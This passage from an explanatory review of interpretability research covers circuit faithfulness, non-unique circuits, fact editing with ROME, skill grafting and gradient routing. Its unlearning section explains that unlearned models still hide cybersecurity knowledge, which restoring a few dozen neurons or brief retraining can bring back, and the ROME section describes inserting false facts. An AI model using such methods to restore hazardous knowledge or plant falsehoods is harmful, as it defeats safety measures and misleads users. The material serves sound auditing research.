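The six pieces form two paths that are easy to follow. In the first, two pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess", and two pieces in the layer 3 attention carry information about her gender to "lost", where the model makes its prediction. In the second, two pieces in the layer 2 MLP detect the verb and raise the probability of pronouns such as "her". The six pieces also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Without the last piece of the first path, the full model's top prediction becomes "his".

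For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers again found six pieces without the adversary. Those on the gender path were less specific, firing in both male and female contexts. When the researchers used these six pieces on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless information about a woman overrides it. The larger subnetworks for the two sentences share 95 pieces at the same positions, which means much of their computation is unrelated to gender.

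The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't fully explain why the model predicts it. They give the word a higher probability than the full model does because they leave out pieces that support other words. As the table shows, the adversary can almost eliminate "her" by switching on the right combination of those other pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much circuit research, wherever researchers switch off everything outside a circuit and never test partial combinations.

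A second case shows that a simple test can miss a necessary step. After the text "< u , v", the model has to predict a closing angle bracket, and it gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing from the full model the pieces that write the layer 1 attention output lowers this to 0.015. But removing the same pieces from a subnetwork of 158 pieces, with everything else switched off, left the probability at almost exactly 1. In the subnetwork, only the adversarial test detected the damage, with the probability falling to 0.021.

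These results are limited evidence because they depend on the adversary's strength. When the adversary searched the whole decomposition for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so such combinations can still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that play no real role on an input. They do not know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the model.

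## How far can a located circuit be trusted?

In the princess sentence, the six pieces produced "her" only while the other pieces were off. Most claims about circuits rest on this kind of test, but a circuit that passes can still be misleading. Other circuits may also pass, or the score may depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. A different batch of prompts may give a different circuit, and some methods find plausible explanations even in networks that have learned nothing.

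### Whether a task has only one circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If researchers keep A and set B to zero, the output is still right on every input. The same is true if they keep only B or keep both, so three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves two, and since A and B are interchangeable, no simplicity rule can distinguish between them.

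Méloux and colleagues call a question about a network identifiable if the evidence singles out one answer. They define the error of an explanation $e$ as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\text{network}),\ S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $q$ is a query, such as what the network outputs when someone forces a node to 1, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which researchers draw queries. $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the network's real answer. The question is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error.

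An ordinary faithfulness test uses a single query, which turns off everything outside the circuit and checks the output. In the example, a second query could force A to 1 while X is 0. The real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which queries will distinguish the candidates.

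In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, that several algorithms fitted the same network, and that a single algorithm could fit different parts of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

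Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They started with the mask-learning method DiscoGP. Once it had found a first set of connections $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model and $\sigma(l_e)$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping connection $e$. The penalty repels the search from connections it has already used. The rest of the objective still rewards circuits that are accurate, small and necessary for the task.

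On the name task, this gave one circuit of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, each less than 4% of the model. With all connections outside it set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies between 91% and 100% overlapped by 5% to 11%.

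Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches on the name task. The circuits had about 930 connections on average and an accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit exaggerates the disagreement. If each search had a 90% chance of keeping a given useful connection, only 12% of the useful connections would appear in all 20 circuits. But this doesn't explain the low overlap between pairs of circuits.

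An exhaustive search within these 11 common connections found a circuit of just three that reaches 86.7% accuracy on its own. The three form a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the intact model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that even these connections are not individually indispensable. They also claim that other circuits can do without the whole path, but those circuits may solve an easier task. Removing the three connections from the circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52%, about the same as a coin toss. When they barred a new search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded only after they separated the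 sentences by the order of the names. With the order fixed, the right answer is always the name in the same place, so a circuit could find it without detecting which name occurs twice.

The three-connection path may perform the task by a method that the model doesn't normally use. Wang and colleagues classed head 7 in layer 10 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The path leaves out the head's queries and keys, so its attention can't depend on the words and should spread evenly over the sentence. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer.

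Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis to explain why so many circuits exist. Near a given input, the model's preference for one name is roughly a sum of small contributions from many connections. Different subsets of these connections can have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. A model with 32,000 connections has an enormous number of subsets, so many will have nearly equal sums. Near equality is enough for accuracy, because a circuit only has to prefer the right name by some margin. Under assumptions of this kind, Chen and colleagues prove that accurate circuits with little overlap must exist.

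The proof explains why a search can find many sufficient sets of connections, but it doesn't establish that the intact model relies on each of them. Chen and colleagues believe the model does, but one of their results counts against treating the two large circuits as independent ways of doing the task. Removing the first circuit removes only 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%. The second circuit must either need those 96 connections or work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

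How much the search has to reproduce also affects how much the circuits overlap. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the name task with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the search was trained only to favour the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the alternative circuits probably exist because choosing between two names is a weak requirement.

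*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more reassuring about differences between circuits. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. Each input contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the target next. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data.

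In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped by 37% on average. Circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation was unrelated to frequency. Connections that ACDC found for only one frequency improved accuracy at the others 81–97% as much as at their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The searches seem to have found a common core of connections, plus different selections of interchangeable extras.

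To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed beforehand that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

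The contrast makes it credible that the copying circuits share one mechanism. However, the evidence comes from one main task and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, and the tests could not detect specialised features inside a component. Even so, low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence on its own that they work differently, and researchers also have to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

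### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the name circuit's faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation. Seth and colleagues point out that changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods, so papers that use different ablations are hard to compare.

Many studies test a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections left on, including connections that the search rejected. Such a study may be testing a much larger circuit than the one it reports. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the effect on the core common to all five conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the core reached an accuracy of about 12% with only its own connections, and keeping its components' other outgoing connections raised this by 85 percentage points.

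Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They used four tasks for which circuits in pretrained language models had already been published, and ten models from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers built to contain known circuits.

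From each known circuit, they made many altered versions by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. They measured each version's faithfulness, which is how closely its predictions matched the model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. They also measured its held-out agreement, which is how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. For one task, they counted correct answers instead of matching ones. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has lower agreement.

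| Replacement used when measuring faithfulness | Misranked pairs, four pretrained tasks | Misranked pairs, ten InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 4–8% | 1–16% |
| Average values | 6–25% | 1–22% |
| Zero | 19–53% | 8–70% |

These figures compare altered circuits with one another, but comparisons with the known circuit in InterpBench gave similar results. When ablation used values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked at most 9% of the pairs in any model, and the higher-scoring circuit's agreement with the model was lower by less than half a percentage point on average. With zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 72% of the pairs in one model, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

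"Worse" here means lower agreement with the model's answers, not a greater distance from the known circuit. Some reversals are unsurprising, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. The test also favours values from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues use the same kind of replacement to measure agreement. Still, the results for zero ablation are bad enough to make it a poor basis for choosing a circuit.

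The same problem affects circuits that automated methods find. On the four pretrained tasks, when ablation used values from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 13% and 24% of pairs of circuits from the same method in the wrong order. These errors were usually small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points of agreement. Using several scores helps only partly, because in about 8% of the comparisons across all three kinds of ablation, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and difference in probability.

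Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so they compute something different from what they would in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to suit the replacement signals. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the result shows only that a suitable set usually exists. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

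Researchers have to change the rest of the network to isolate a circuit, but the change may alter what the circuit does. Less disruptive replacements reduce this problem. Restoring a few signals can also reveal which outside inputs the circuit depends on, and those inputs may belong in the explanation.

### How much circuits change between runs

A circuit that reflects something lasting in the model should not depend much on which prompts the researchers used. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined this for EAP-IG in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

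They trace part of the variation to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the total change in a connection's signal by the average gradient over the steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80% of the steps and from 1 to 3 over the rest, and the model's score rises one-for-one with the signal up to 1 and then stays constant. The average gradient is 0.8, so EAP-IG estimates an effect of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while the true effect is 1.

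Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step:

$$I(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x^k} \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

where $M$ is the score, $a^k$ is the signal after step $k$ and $x^k$ is the input at that point. In the example, the first part of the path contributes 1 × 1 and the rest contributes 0 × 2, which gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, when several branches simply add up to the output, CEAP ranks them in the same order as exact patching would, while EAP-IG may not. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's in most of their experiments, and were about equally faithful. The new method therefore reduces this source of variation without removing it.

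Arbitrary choices can also change which circuit a method finds. ACDC goes through the heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order on the name task, the circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. They also found that EAP's circuits changed when they used different names in the same sentences.

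Repeating the search helps separate stable connections from accidental ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, about 70% of the connections found for a given word frequency appeared in all three repeats in the smallest Pythia model, but only 21–27% did in the largest. The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on one another's test prompts. Keeping only the connections that appeared in most repeats raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A single run on a large model therefore doesn't reliably show which connections matter, even if its circuit performs well.

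A more serious problem is that rewording the prompts can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues located a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched groups of sentence templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for the name task and the greater-than task also depended on the template, in both GPT-2 small and a Pythia model.

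Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. In one of their examples, patching a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs in another sentence. But most of their evidence concerns overlap between circuits, and the copying experiments show that circuits with different connections can do the same job. It is hard to tell how many of the differences between circuits reflect different algorithms without testing each template's circuit on the other templates.

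Training sparser models doesn't clearly solve the problem. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

Faithfulness can also vary wildly from one prompt to the next, though Wu and colleagues think this is mostly harmless. They define it as a ratio,

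$$\Phi = \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{model}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the score changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If the change is 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the gap is only 0.2. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.4, faithfulness is a respectable-looking 50%, but the gap is twice as large. In their experiments, the extreme ratios usually came from prompts on which the model's own change was close to zero. This may account for some of the enormous outliers that Miller and colleagues found for the name circuit. Reporting the gap as well as the ratio makes such cases easy to recognise.

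### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method might also find a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. The obvious control is to run it on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports incompatible explanations even for random networks. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching an algorithm to a network's activations can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

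In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this control into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised networks and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score of the explanation for the trained network, $T_b$ is the score for randomised network $b$, and # counts the randomised networks that do at least as well. For a circuit, the score could be its faithfulness. With 20 randomised networks, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. By the usual threshold of 0.05, a single match is enough to fail.

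Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. They first trained probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, which many studies would report as a finding, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and the words alone reveal a lot about the sentiment.

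Other properties passed the test only in part. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. For the locations of places, the researchers used a small Pythia model and randomised everything except the embeddings. By the final layers, the trained model's activations gave the locations more accurately than the randomised model's did, so training had added something. These experiments support using the test, but they don't show how often published circuits would fail it.

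The choice of control determines what a successful test means. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all, while randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block's training matters. A partly trained model can help show when the behaviour's mechanism appeared. None of these controls shows that a circuit is unique. In the network with two copies of X, a circuit containing only A or only B could easily outperform the circuits in randomised networks.

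A different control keeps the trained network and randomises the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of connections. Applying the formula above gives *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. But this is an easy test, because the random connections did not have to link up, and a set that doesn't carry a signal from the input to the output has little chance of doing the task.

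In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues consider this work the closest existing example of the practice they recommend. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail to show both sufficiency and necessity.

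### The checks in a careful study

Several of these checks are now available in standard software. The library that Seth and colleagues released measures a circuit's faithfulness under two kinds of intervention, its stability across samples, its robustness to changes in the prompts, its advantage over random circuits, and its performance on a related task. The last of these is a ratio,

$$T = \frac{F_{\text{related task}}}{F_{\text{original task}}}$$

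so a circuit whose faithfulness is 0.8 on the original task and 0.6 on the related one scores 0.75. The library doesn't report a number if faithfulness on the original task is close to zero, since the ratio would mean little.

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit in several ways | The score depends on one replacement value | Other circuits may score as well |
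| Ablate the circuit itself | The model can do the task without it | The damage may extend to other tasks |
| Repeat the search with new prompts and settings | The search kept these connections by accident | Every run may share the same error |
| Test the circuit on reworded prompts and related tasks | The circuit works for only one template | It may fail on wordings nobody tried |
| Compare it with random circuits of the same size | Any circuit of this size would do | A better circuit may exist |
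| Apply the method to randomised networks | The method finds equally good results without training | Several explanations may fit the trained network |
| Apply the method to models with known circuits | The method fails even in simple cases | Ordinary models may be harder |

Another check is to search again while penalizing overlap with the first circuit. If the search finds a second circuit that can do the task, the first isn't the only one that can, but this doesn't settle which of them the intact model uses. If the search finds none, that is weak evidence that the first is unique, because the search may have missed one. Testing the circuits on each other's prompts and intervening on single components inside them can narrow down the possibilities.

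Méloux and colleagues argue that most of this is practical even for large models. Researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate how much a result varies, and some randomised controls need at most one run of the model. They do not ask for such tests in exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. When a study claims to have found a mechanism, they want it to state which inputs, kinds of explanation and measure of error it used, and to report all the explanations if several fit equally well. For the network with two copies of X, an ordinary faithfulness test would justify reporting only that either path is enough.

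## Does knowing where a behaviour sits make it easier to change?

Experiments on factual knowledge have cast doubt on two inferences about locating and editing parts of a network. The first is that if a fact or skill sits in one component, editing that component will change it and leave everything else alone. Researchers often hope for this, much as the engineer in Yona's Photoshop example looks for the serial-number check in order to disable it. The second is that a successful edit is evidence that the researchers found the right place.

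### Editing a fact in one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to link the recall of facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, to MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. On average over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs there raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

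They proposed that a middle MLP layer works like a lookup table. The layer's neurons produce a vector that identifies the subject, called the key. A matrix $W$ then turns the key into another vector, the value, which carries facts about the subject. To change a fact, one would change what $W$ returns for one key. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name. Average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name to get the key $k_*$.
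2. Use gradients to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The effect on another subject depends on how similar its key is. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ had length 1, a key whose dot product with $k_*$ was 0.3 would receive 30% of the change, and a key at right angles would receive none. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the edit away from directions that many keys share.

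Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A good edit should carry over to rewordings without affecting similar subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in rewordings | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
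| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. Two competing methods also changed the model's description of Millikan, making him a medical scientist like Curie.

ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit. Still, the edits generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

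### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

The match between tracing and editing was an average over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability each layer could restore. They then used ROME to edit the fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

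$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Knowing where tracing placed a fact barely helped predict whether an edit would change it. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

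These percentages partly reflect ROME's average score, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the layer's apparent importance may come from the lower score at that last layer. But the conclusion also held for rewordings and similar subjects, for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero.

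Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to bring it closer to causal tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's name, as in the tracing experiment. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though the layer left far more variance unexplained than in the original task.

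### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Causal tracing finds where information about a fact is present in the activations during a run. Editing instead requires a place where changing the weights is enough to change the answer. Because the layers' contributions add up, an edit to one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit for "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 ends up adding 12 to the logit for "Paris", the answer changes, even though layers 16 to 20 still add 5 to the logit for "Seattle".

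Hase and colleagues suggest, as an explanation they did not test, that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because the same edit might have succeeded in another layer.

Tracing still helped somewhat with editing by pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But it did not reliably show which layer to edit for a particular fact. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't rule out that localisation helps with other kinds of behaviour.

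### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

An edit can outweigh a fact without removing it from the network. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of localisation could avoid this. They argue that methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select the parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer in a particular format, which a question in another format may bypass. They therefore looked for the earlier MLP layers that retrieve the fact when the model reads the subject's name.

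They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a set of athletes who each play one of three sports. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest as candidates for the lookup. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that feed those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen components to make the model give a wrong answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, with the same number of trainable weights.

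Edits to the lookup layers were more robust. In the main experiment, which edited models to give the wrong sport for either 16 or 64 athletes, these were the only edits that carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. A likely reason is that the edits guided by causal tracing left the true sport in the early layers, where probes could still detect it almost 100% of the time.

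These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They also suggest that localisation can help when researchers know what a component does, and not only that it matters. The relearning evidence is narrow, however, because for the more varied facts retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

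A readable unit doesn't guarantee an edit without side effects either. A paper listed by MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, found that intervening on several sparse autoencoder features could make a model unlearn several topics, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Temporary changes may be easier. Shone and Dunlap steered models by adding the vectors that chosen neurons write to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained steering methods.

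### Copying a skill with a few thousand weights

A skill that a model acquires in fine-tuning may be easier to locate than a fact from its original training, because researchers can compare the weights before and after. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on 13 tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then looked for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that would give the original model the same skill. The combined, or grafted, model has weights

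$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight they copied and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. They used gradient descent to choose $\gamma$, because simply taking the weights that had changed most worked much worse for small sets.

Copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's weights, fewer than 8,500, into the original model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. Guessing would score about 50% on that task, so the grafted model kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

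Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on several tasks together and found that the weights for different tasks hardly overlapped. When they copied the weights for some of the tasks into the original model, it gained those skills and related ones, but not the others. In this case, knowing where a behaviour sits makes it easier to move. But the researchers had to fine-tune the model first, so their method locates a change they had already made and doesn't show how to make a new one.

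The result also depends on how the model learned the skill. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, small grafts performed poorly unless the researchers penalised the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. The original model probably supplies most of the ability. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which would explain how a few thousand weights can be enough.

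A small edit to a model's weights can have a large effect even if the skill it brings out is not contained in the edit. In November 2026, researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without ordinary training. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the edit changed about 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

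Most of Qwen's gain in maths came from fixing a fault, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Qwen repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33% afterwards. With its long reasoning mode switched off, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. In a Google model that rarely repeats itself, similar edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit seems to have acted on whatever was stopping Qwen from finishing its answers, and not on its mathematical ability, which was already present elsewhere in the model.

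### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model is harder than changing one answer, because the model should have no way left to retrieve it. Developers try to remove knowledge through unlearning, which usually means further training that lowers a model's performance on a hazardous subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Their figures appear in a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

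The usual test of unlearning has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter from A to D. Some unlearned models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

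Looking at individual neurons helped to explain how the models could fail the test and still favour the right answer. Four of the methods block the answer near the output, so it emerges partway through the layers and disappears only towards the end. These methods had made neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active in one case. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the right answers back to first place.

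Other methods work more like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Text about cybersecurity acts as the trigger and disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were of this kind. In a separate experiment on two methods, Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in the same direction. When they removed that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

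The few dozen neurons were probably blocking answers stored elsewhere, not storing the answers to many different questions themselves, since Shone and Dunlap found that a single fact usually involves many neurons. Restoring the neurons requires the original model, so this is evidence about the mechanism more than a practical attack. An attacker could instead fine-tune the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and the models' accuracy on other, unrelated facts returned to 88% of its original level (also reported by 新智元).

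The nine models that failed the answer-ranking test may have lost more of their knowledge, or their computation may be too disordered for the test to detect what knowledge remains. Localisation was useful in this work mainly for auditing. It was easier to find the neurons that hid the knowledge than it would be to find and delete the knowledge.

### Choosing the location before training

Models that researchers have pruned to remove a concept can quickly relearn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, suggest this may be because the exact parts responsible are so hard to find after training. They propose deciding in advance where the network will learn something, so nobody has to search for it later.

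In ordinary training, gradients flow backwards from the loss and determine how each weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies them by a mask that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over the nodes $u$ that take input from node $v$, and $\alpha^i_{(v,u)}$ is the mask for example $i$ on the connection between them. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Where $\alpha$ is 0, the example can't change earlier parts of the network through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to each prediction, but the example updates only the chosen region.

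In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They trained the first 16 numbers only on the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 only on the digits 5 to 9. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for all the digits from 0 to 4. Without routing, a code learned from one group of digits also works well for the other.

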